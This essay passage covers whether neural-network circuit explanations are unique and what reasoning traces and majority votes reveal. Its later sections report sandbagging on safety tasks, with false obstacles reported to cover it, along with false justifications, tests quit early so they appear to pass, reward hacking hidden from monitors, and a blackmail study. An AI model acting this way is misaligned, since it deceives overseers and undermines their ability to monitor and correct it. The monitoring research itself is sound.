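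John Anderson, a psychologist, argued in 1978 that behaviour can't settle some disputes of this kind. When people judge whether two drawn shapes are the same, they take longer the further one shape is turned from the other. Perhaps they rotate a mental picture. Or perhaps they store a list of statements about the shape and update the angle in small steps. Anderson showed how to build a rival of this sort in general. Suppose one theory holds that the mind applies a process T to a picture, and let f translate pictures into statements without losing information. The rival applies this process to the statements:

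T′ = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

In the rival theory, each step turns the statements back into a picture, applies the first theory's operation, and translates the result into statements again. The two theories then predict the same outputs, and the same response times if the rival's steps take as long as the first theory's.

Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that matching predictions isn't enough. The rival theory fits the data only because someone built it from the original. It doesn't independently explain why larger turns should take longer, and the same method would have produced a rival to fit the opposite result. This is a good reason to prefer the original theory, but it doesn't prove the rival is false.

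Anderson said that physiological evidence might settle the question. Researchers who study neural networks have all of the equivalent evidence, because they can read every number in a network, change any of them, and run the network again.

### Searching a tiny network exhaustively

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this access is enough to make explanations identifiable, meaning that exactly one explanation satisfies a fixed set of standards. They used a network small enough that they could check every candidate circuit. It had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

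There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. So when a network computes XOR, it makes sense to ask which algorithm it uses and where.

Some researchers first look for the circuit where the computation happens, by deleting part of the network and checking whether the rest still gives the same outputs. They then interpret the circuit by deciding which activity levels of each neuron count as 0 and which as 1, so that the neuron acts as a logic gate on the neurons that feed it.

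Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. Suppose they think certain neurons represent whether at least one input is 1. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the network outputs 1. If the researchers then set those neurons to the activity they have when both inputs are 0, the output should change to 0, as it does when they make the same change in the algorithm. The network and the algorithm are causally aligned if their outputs agree after every such change.

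Uniqueness failed in four ways:

- 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly by themselves.
- Each of these circuits had 536 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.
- Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR, and both aligned perfectly with the network.
- The same algorithm could align with different sets of neurons. They found 159 perfect alignments for the two algorithms together.

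Larger networks had more explanations. In networks trained on various logic gates, widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

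These totals overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if one has an extra connection that does nothing. Running a circuit alone also shows what those neurons can do, which may not be what they did in the whole network. The alignment results are harder to dismiss, because those tests change values inside the intact network, and two different algorithms still passed.

The researchers could check every number and still had thousands of candidate descriptions, so the problem wasn't missing evidence, as it was with the professor's hint. Either their standards were too weak, or one network can have several correct descriptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes the second possibility seriously and criticises the common assumption that a network has one true division into parts.

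Méloux and colleagues consider both responses. A pragmatist can accept many explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the model. The paper cites a dispute over a method for locating variables in networks. Critics said that the method's edits might work through normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still allowed prediction and control. That reply is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the written 72 helped produce the answer, because they need to rule out dormant pathways.

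The stricter options are meant to reduce the number of candidate explanations. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a very different explanation. A more promising requirement, from the theory of causal abstraction, is that an explanation must account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. Researchers could also require explanations to pass several kinds of test at different levels. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that uniqueness is always achievable. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motions with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, and no experiment favours either.

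### Several circuits in one language model

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports several circuits for one task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each produced the right name every time when the researchers set all other connections to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, about 4% of the distinct connections in the two combined.

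Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, but one of their results casts doubt on this. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, we would expect the model to still perform the task. The 96 connections the circuits share may have an effect out of proportion to their number, or the leftover connections may have interfered.

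A core of three connections, which formed a chain from the input to the output, was enough for 87% accuracy by itself. Deleting any one of them from the full model lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but deleting any two left it at about 31%. These connections are redundant causes of the kind Mueller described. Even the core wasn't strictly necessary, because when the researchers split the task by the order of the names, they found good circuits without it for each order.

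The circuits also overlapped more when they had to reproduce more of the model's behavior. With another search method, circuits that only had to pick the right name shared as little as 6% of their connections. When they also had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%.

Describing the model in terms of larger components can also help identify a single description. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested sets of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) on the same kind of task, using GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed. In each of the five, exactly one pair of heads was enough to pass the paper's threshold, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. Models that behave almost identically can therefore differ inside, even when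 an individual model has a unique smallest set of heads.

### Circuits that seem interchangeable and circuits that don't

Circuits with different connections might still carry out the same computation. In June 2026, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Given a sequence such as A B C D followed later by A B C, the model must continue with D. They used five open Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varied only how common the words were.

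In the four larger models, circuits found with words of different frequencies shared 37% to 56% of their connections on average. Repeated searches with equally common words gave only slightly more overlap, so the search itself caused much of the difference between circuits.

The circuits nevertheless seemed to do the same job. For example, connections that appeared only in the circuits for rare words helped with common words almost as much as with rare ones. The researchers also inserted the internal state from one prompt into another with words of a different frequency. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time.

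To make sure their analysis could detect a real difference, they trained small models to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and use a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, a separate test confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

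Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search is unstable and that many sets of connections are good enough. They don't claim to have shown that the model has several independent routes to the answer.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) reported circuits that were not interchangeable. Mahale asked whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. For that use, two competent analysts would need to reach compatible conclusions. Mahale analysed GPT-2 small on the name task under thousands of combinations of reasonable settings, 7,561 of which produced a usable circuit. A program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that contributed most to it.

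Two of these statements differed 73% of the time. The most common statement pointed to the model's early layers, and the second most common pointed to its late layers. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, they still differed 27% of the time.

Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same questions right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of questions, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits do not perform the same computation.

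### Whether methods or tasks explain the conflict

| Study | Models and task | What changed between circuits | Shared connections | Accuracy of circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (main pair) | GPT-2 small, choosing a name | second search avoided the first circuit | 4% | 100% |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | four larger Pythia models, copying | word frequency and repeated searches | 37% to 59% | 88% to 96% |
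| Mahale | GPT-2 small, choosing a name | analysis settings | 4% (median) | 51% to 95% |

The accuracy column suggests that differences in method explain much of the conflict. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time. Two circuits that can barely do a task may fail on different questions without being rival explanations of how the model succeeds.

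A difference in size also lowers the overlap. A circuit with ten connections can share at most 0.1% of the combined total with one that has 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Nearly a fifth of Mahale's pairs were of this kind.

The search methods differed too. Mahale's methods scored each connection separately. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a method from the same family. In the four larger models, the circuits it produced were only 2% to 15% accurate when they were the same size as the team's main circuits.

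The figures for agreement between circuits don't settle the matter either. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in those models. But circuits with accuracies of 88% to 96% would agree on about 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated, so their kappa might also be close to zero. The case for interchangeability in the June study rests on swapping circuits and internal states, which Mahale didn't try. Mahale also doesn't say whether the agreement figure covers only circuits tested on the same prompts. If it includes others, we should expect a low kappa.

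The task may still matter, because copying a sequence follows one simple rule, while the name task may give a model more ways to succeed. Bayat Makou and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their main tests on choosing between "is" and "are", so their finding isn't limited to copying, but they didn't test the name task. The next step is to take Mahale's most accurate circuits, match them for size, and run the June tests on them.

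### Alternatives when the model is unsure

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied small groups of neurons instead of whole circuits, using two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The main character is Simba and the killer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activity to what it was when the model was asked only for the main character. This often made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar".

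Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, in three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. In 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 4 of the 13 cases where the preference was stronger. The pattern is tentative, because Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong preference after seeing results from one of the models.

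The number of separate sets of neurons that can reverse the model's answer may also be a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. The effects of the neurons roughly added up. Suppose each of 12 neurons can lower the model's preference for its answer by one point. If the preference is 1.5 points, any two neurons can reverse it, so the group contains six pairs that share no neurons. If it is 6.5 points, reversing it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. The number of separate sets depends on how hard the answer is to change, even though the same 12 neurons contribute in the same way in both cases.

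### Whether two written paths use different computations

None of these circuit studies compares two written solutions to the same problem. The closest evidence on the bus question comes from Fan and colleagues, who found numbers from both paths during a single run of one network. That network processes 150 internal positions several times and then writes only the answer. It was trained to represent the steps of a written solution in these positions, and the written solution for the bus question followed the hours-first path.

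The researchers converted each position into probabilities for the next token to see what it represented. The number 24, a daily distance that appears only in the other path, was the top candidate at one position, with probability 0.77. The other daily distance, 18, came second at another position with probability 0.14.

Fan and colleagues found the same tendency across 341 questions that had a second valid path. Of the numbers found only in that path, 64% were among the top five candidates at some position. A number from the training path typically had a probability of about 93% at its best position, compared with 1.4% for one from the second path and 0.03% for a random number from another question.

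This doesn't show that the model followed both paths. The question contains both 2 and 12, so the model might multiply them to get 24 without going on to add up the days. Random numbers from other questions are a weak control for this. A better control would use numbers from the question whose products aren't part of any valid path. Fan and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the 24 changed the answer, so the 24 may have played no part in producing 108.

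Other direct comparisons seem to be scarce. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Subhabrata Dutta and colleagues found in 2024 that several pathways in Llama 2 7B contributed to the answer at once, some drawing on the written trace and others on the question or on worked examples in the prompt. Like the parallel routes Claude used to add 36 and 59, these pathways operated within one run. The classifiers that could tell step-by-step solutions from instructed rationalisations come closer to a direct comparison, because they were applied to traces with the same answer. But they distinguished two ways of producing a trace, not two methods of solving the problem.

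### What would settle it

The computations behind two written paths must differ in some respect, because the network processes 6 × 12 in one run and 24 + 24 + 24 in the other. It may still use the same components for the arithmetic in both. The runs could then share a description in terms of components, but their descriptions in terms of hours and distances would differ.

A model that writes the hours-first path may also rely on daily distances that it never mentions. To test this, researchers could look for an internal representation of 24 in such a run and replace it with the representation of 26. The answer should move from 108 towards 114 (3 × 26 + 36) if the model relied on the daily path, and stay at 108 if it relied only on the written steps. To check the method, they could make the earlier change from 72 to 84 inside the network instead of in the text.

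Settling the dispute about circuits requires the same kind of test, one where two candidate circuits predict different results. Some of the 85 XOR circuits might fail if researchers required them to predict the effect of every possible change to the network. If two descriptions agreed about every possible change, it would be hard to say what made one correct and the other wrong, though there might still be independent reasons, of the kind Pylyshyn demanded, to favour one of them.

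Finding out whether the trace mattered may not require a unique circuit. Thousands of candidate circuits could differ in which connections do the multiplication. If every candidate that passes the tests includes a route by which the written 72 affects the answer, these differences don't cast doubt on the role of that step.

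## What a reader may conclude from one trace, from many, and from a vote

Most people who rely on traces can't search the network for the path from a 72 written in the trace to the answer. A customer usually has one trace, an auditor may have a few hundred, and the user of a system that picks answers by vote may see only the winning answer. Whether that is enough evidence depends on the claim they want to make.

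### "The model can reason this way"

A single run that gets from 3 × 2 = 6 hours to 108 shows that the model can produce the hours-first derivation for this problem, provided that the trace is valid and the model wrote it unaided. Asking again with different hours and speeds would test whether the model can do so more generally.

A single trace is weak evidence of how often the model takes the path it shows. If a path appears in 5% of runs, a reader who sees one random trace has a 5% chance of seeing that path. If a vendor samples 20 traces and picks one to show, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 takes that path. An auditor should therefore ask how the vendor chose the trace.

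Nor does one trace show what the model can't do, since it may be able to produce other methods on request.

### "This run used this step"

To tell whether the network relied on a step in a particular run, a reader needs that run's trace, but the trace is not enough. It shows only that the step was in the network's input when the network produced the answer. Even a hundred more traces would help little, because they record other runs.

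The best evidence comes from altering this trace, as in the test that changes the written 72 to 84. An easier test is to have the model answer the question many times without writing a trace. If it almost always fails, the answer probably depended on something in the trace, though this test doesn't show which step. A reader who can do neither test can conclude only that the trace contains the step and that the answer follows from it.

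### "The model usually answers for this reason"

For this to be true, the reason has to appear in most runs and affect the answer when it does. Random sampling can show how often it appears. If 15 of 20 traces give the reason, the true share is probably between about 50% and 90%. If 75 of 100 do, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%.

We need an experiment to find out whether the reason affects the answer, because a reason can appear in many traces and have little or no effect. In the blackmail study, for instance, removing statements about survival hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail.

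Repeating one question can also fail to reveal a cause that affects every run. Researchers saw Gemini's tendency to answer no about the river and the salt flat only when they reversed the question. In an earlier version of that study, Arcuschin and colleagues put the rate of such after-the-fact rationalisation at 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reversing the question is therefore more useful for some models than for others, but it requires only one extra question.

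### "Factor X played no part"

A trace that doesn't mention a factor is very weak evidence for this claim. Suppose a hint influences every run but only 10% of traces mention it. One trace then misses it 90% of the time. If a share p of traces mention the factor, the chance that n independent traces all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, this falls to about 10% at 22 traces.

| Share of traces that mention the factor | Chance that one trace misses it | Traces needed for a 10% chance of missing it | Traces needed for a 1% chance |
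|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 8 | 16 |
| 10% | 90% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 99% | 230 | 459 |
| 0% | 100% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Reading more traces won't reveal a factor that the model never writes down. Finding no mention in 100 traces suggests that the model mentions the factor less than about 3% of the time, but doesn't limit how much the factor could influence the answer. Some hints come close to never being mentioned. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, faithful@k, which uses the same kind of arithmetic, barely rose for these hints even with 16 traces.

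The table also assumes that the rate is the same for every question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of about 25%, from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), is an average across questions. If every question had that rate, eight traces would usually be enough to reveal a hint. But if the model always mentioned the hint on a quarter of the questions and never on the rest, all eight traces for a randomly chosen question would omit it 75% of the time.

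A trace can also give a false reason in place of the factor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer in their traces instead of recording the shortcut. Reading more traces of this kind could make someone more confident in the wrong explanation.

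Researchers can test whether a factor influences a model by changing that factor and comparing the results. OpenAI did this with its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers had noticed that when the model worked on AI safety, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist, but most of the traces contained no obvious decision to underperform. They then set matched coding tasks, framing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The comparison shows that the framing mattered but not why. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that the model may treat the safety tasks as dubious without openly refusing them.

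Such comparisons need a lot of data. If each attempt either passed or failed, a team would need almost 500 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16%. Even with enough data, experiments can support the claim that a factor changes the overall rate by less than three points, but almost never the claim that it played no part. The factor might help in some runs and hurt in others, or it might have produced the answer in this run even though the model would have reached the same answer without it.

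### Why a warning sign can be useful anyway

These limits matter less to someone who only needs to decide which runs to investigate. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for automated monitors that read a model's traces and flag signs of misbehaviour. Developers can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look into it further. The paper grants that traces are incomplete but argues that they can still add a layer of safety.

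To serve as a warning sign, a phrase in a trace only has to appear more often when something is wrong. Suppose a model cheats in one of every 100 coding runs, and the phrase "Let's hack" appears in 40% of the traces from cheating runs and 1% of the others. In 10,000 runs, the phrase appears in 40 cheating runs and 99 of the others. A run with the phrase therefore has a 29% chance of being a cheating run, up from 1%. This is true even if the phrase didn't cause the cheating and other traces lead to the same cheat without it.

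The absence of the phrase is much less informative than its presence. In the same example, a run without the phrase still has a 0.6% chance of being a cheat, not far below the original 1%. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a harmless-looking trace isn't strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

They give two reasons to expect warning signs. On hard enough tasks, a model has to use its trace as working memory. On easier ones, it may still tend to write its plans down, although later training could remove that habit. The first reason is stronger, but it has gaps, because some harmful actions need little reasoning and a model might write down only the innocent part of a plan. It may also apply to fewer tasks over time. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra could increasingly solve hard problems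 without detailed written steps.

Tests of monitors have given mixed results. In OpenAI research from 2025, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of the cases in which the model quit tests early to make them appear to pass. A monitor that also read the trace caught 95%, as Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports.

The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite in a simulation. With only the actions to go on, its monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. With the full trace as well, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many records this involved or explain why the monitor did worse with the trace. The trace may have contained a plausible excuse that the monitor accepted. If so, a simple precaution is to have the monitor judge the actions before it sees the trace, and then use the trace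 only to add suspicion. It would then miss no more violations than it does from actions alone, though it might raise more false alarms.

### When training removes the signs

A monitor's success also depends on whether the model keeps writing down what the monitor looks for. Korbak and colleagues warned that rewarding or punishing the content of a trace during training could make it less revealing. Google later found this in a small training run that was not part of any production model, where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

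Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with reward hacking (shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

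Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. But suppose that hacks rose by 26%, as the features that suggest them did. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and only slightly fewer, 80, at the end, while the number it hid would have risen from 11 to 46. The suspicious words apparently disappeared faster than the admissions did, so a careful reader would miss less than a keyword search would.

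Nearly two-thirds of the hacks still left a sign in the trace, so monitoring was still useful. But the figures don't show whether the other hacks would have left a sign in a different run. Reading more traces would help if they sometimes did. If the model had learned never to mention certain hacks, only checks on its actions or internals would find them. Google now avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

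### When the answer comes from a vote

Self-consistency relies on a majority vote among traces, and the traditional reason to trust a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem. If three voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, and larger groups do better. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that this guarantee fails when language models' errors are correlated.

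If a model always answers 70% of questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the others, a vote among a thousand of its traces is still right only 70% of the time. A large majority is therefore good evidence of what the model tends to answer, but much weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

Removing any one of the 90 traces that ended in 108 wouldn't change the result of the vote. A system that displays one of them as the reasoning behind its answer therefore gives an example of a vote for 108 but doesn't explain the outcome.

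### Three traces and a contract

When an answer is chosen by vote, there may be no shared reason to show the reader. Legal scholars and philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, traces it to work on court cases by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986 and a mathematical treatment by List and Pettit in 2002. In the standard example, three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it.

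Nothing in the arithmetic requires the voters to be people. Suppose one model writes three traces about the case:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Trace 2 | no | yes | no |
| Trace 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each trace is consistent, and "not liable" wins by two to one. But the contract is valid in two of the three traces, and the defendant broke it in two. The two "not liable" traces give different reasons, and each reason conflicts with the other two traces. A lawyer who saw only trace 2 would prepare to argue about whether the contract was valid, and one who saw only trace 3, about the defendant's conduct.

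Sampling more traces doesn't necessarily help. If 34 of 100 traces resemble trace 1, 33 resemble trace 2 and 33 resemble trace 3, "not liable" wins the vote 66 to 34, even though 67 traces accept each premise.

*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) defines two ways to handle such a case. A conclusion-based procedure takes the majority verdict, as self-consistency does. A premise-based procedure takes the majority position on each premise and infers the verdict from those, which here gives "liable". The premise-based result has a coherent justification, but it isn't clearly the better answer. If we treat the 67% support for each premise as the probability that it is true, and the two premises as independent, the chance that both are true is about 45%.

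Grandi also proves that majority voting avoids this paradox exactly when the logical rules linking the issues can be written as conditions that each involve at most two issues. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so if most traces accept A and most accept B, at least one trace accepts both. But three majorities may have no voter in common. In the contract case, the majorities for a valid contract, for a breach and against liability overlap in pairs, but no trace belongs to all three. The same problem can arise whenever an answer depends on two separate findings, as it does in many legal and medical questions.

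### Whether voting makes traces more faithful

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether voting favours answers the model has properly worked out. The test used four models on 100 GSM8K problems, with one, five or 20 traces per problem. Mehta also asked each model for the answer without any working, and counted a trace as faithful if its answer differed from this immediate answer.

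| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 traces | "Faithful" traces with 1, 5 and 20 traces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 54%, 51%, 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74%, 74% | 27%, 89%, 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 44%, 48%, 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 26%, 21%, 22% |

This measure differs from faithfulness in the usual sense. If a model can also reach 108 without writing out steps, its trace scores zero even if the run used every step. A trace scores one if it leads the model to abandon a correct immediate answer. In principle, the immediate answer is also the same for every trace on a question, so all the traces that agree with the winning answer get the same score, and the measure can't show which of them the model relied on.

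A change in the service or a fault in reading the answers seems a more likely cause of Claude's jump from 27% to 89% than overthinking, which is Mehta's explanation. Mehta suggests that generating several paths leads the model to second-guess correct answers. This is hard to accept because a model writing one of five traces has no access to the other four. Mehta also scored each trace separately and used the same prompt and temperature however many traces there were, so the average score should stay about the same, as it roughly did for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Claude's exact accuracy of 74.3% also hints at a problem, because 100 problems marked right or wrong can only give a whole percentage. The study doesn't give good reason to think that voting makes a model's traces more or less faithful.

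### Keeping the rival justifications

A system can show the different reasons behind the vote instead of one winning trace, as the merged graphs of Parulekar and colleagues do. The best-supported justification for an answer and another justification for the same answer typically shared only 29% of their steps. On one science question, four traces calculated a probability from an inner product and four from a ratio of lengths, and the graph kept both methods.

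The graph can also show where a majority went wrong. One question asked whether Alice was related to Bob under a tax rule covering children of the taxpayer's brother or sister. In eight of 12 traces, the model answered no because it took Alice to be the taxpayer. In the other four, it correctly worked out that she was the daughter of Bob's brother. A reader can use the graph to find the disputed step and check it against the rule, whereas a tally shows only the eight-to-four split.

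Across seven sets of questions, the graphs were right 69.4% of the time and simple voting 69.0%, so the graphs are useful mainly for what they show. They improved accuracy more on the 5% of questions where the vote was tied, where they were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for breaking the tie at random.

In the contract case, the method would show that the verdict has two separate justifications, but its weights are less helpful. Suppose every trace states the same case facts and bases its verdict directly on its findings about the contract and the breach. "Liable" gets a weight of 1/3 × 2/3, because one trace reaches it from findings that two traces share. "Not liable" gets 2/3 × 1/3, because two traces reach it but each relies on a finding of its own. The method would break this tie by majority vote. If the graph included one more step that restated the verdict, the method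 would multiply by the verdict's share again, and "not liable" would win without a tie-break. The result can therefore depend on how finely the software divides the reasoning.

Parulekar and colleagues describe a step's support as "corroboration, not verification", because an error that appears in many traces gains support in the same way as a correct step. The graph is also an interpretation of the traces. People who checked 90 of the extracted steps judged 64% fully grounded in the original text and 32% partly grounded. Producing the graphs took about four times as many tokens as voting.

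The method did no better than voting on a set of questions about short stories, where correct traces tended to reach the answer by different approaches. A sound justification can get a low weight simply because there are other sound ones, so agreement on steps is a poor guide to correctness when a question has several good routes to its answer.
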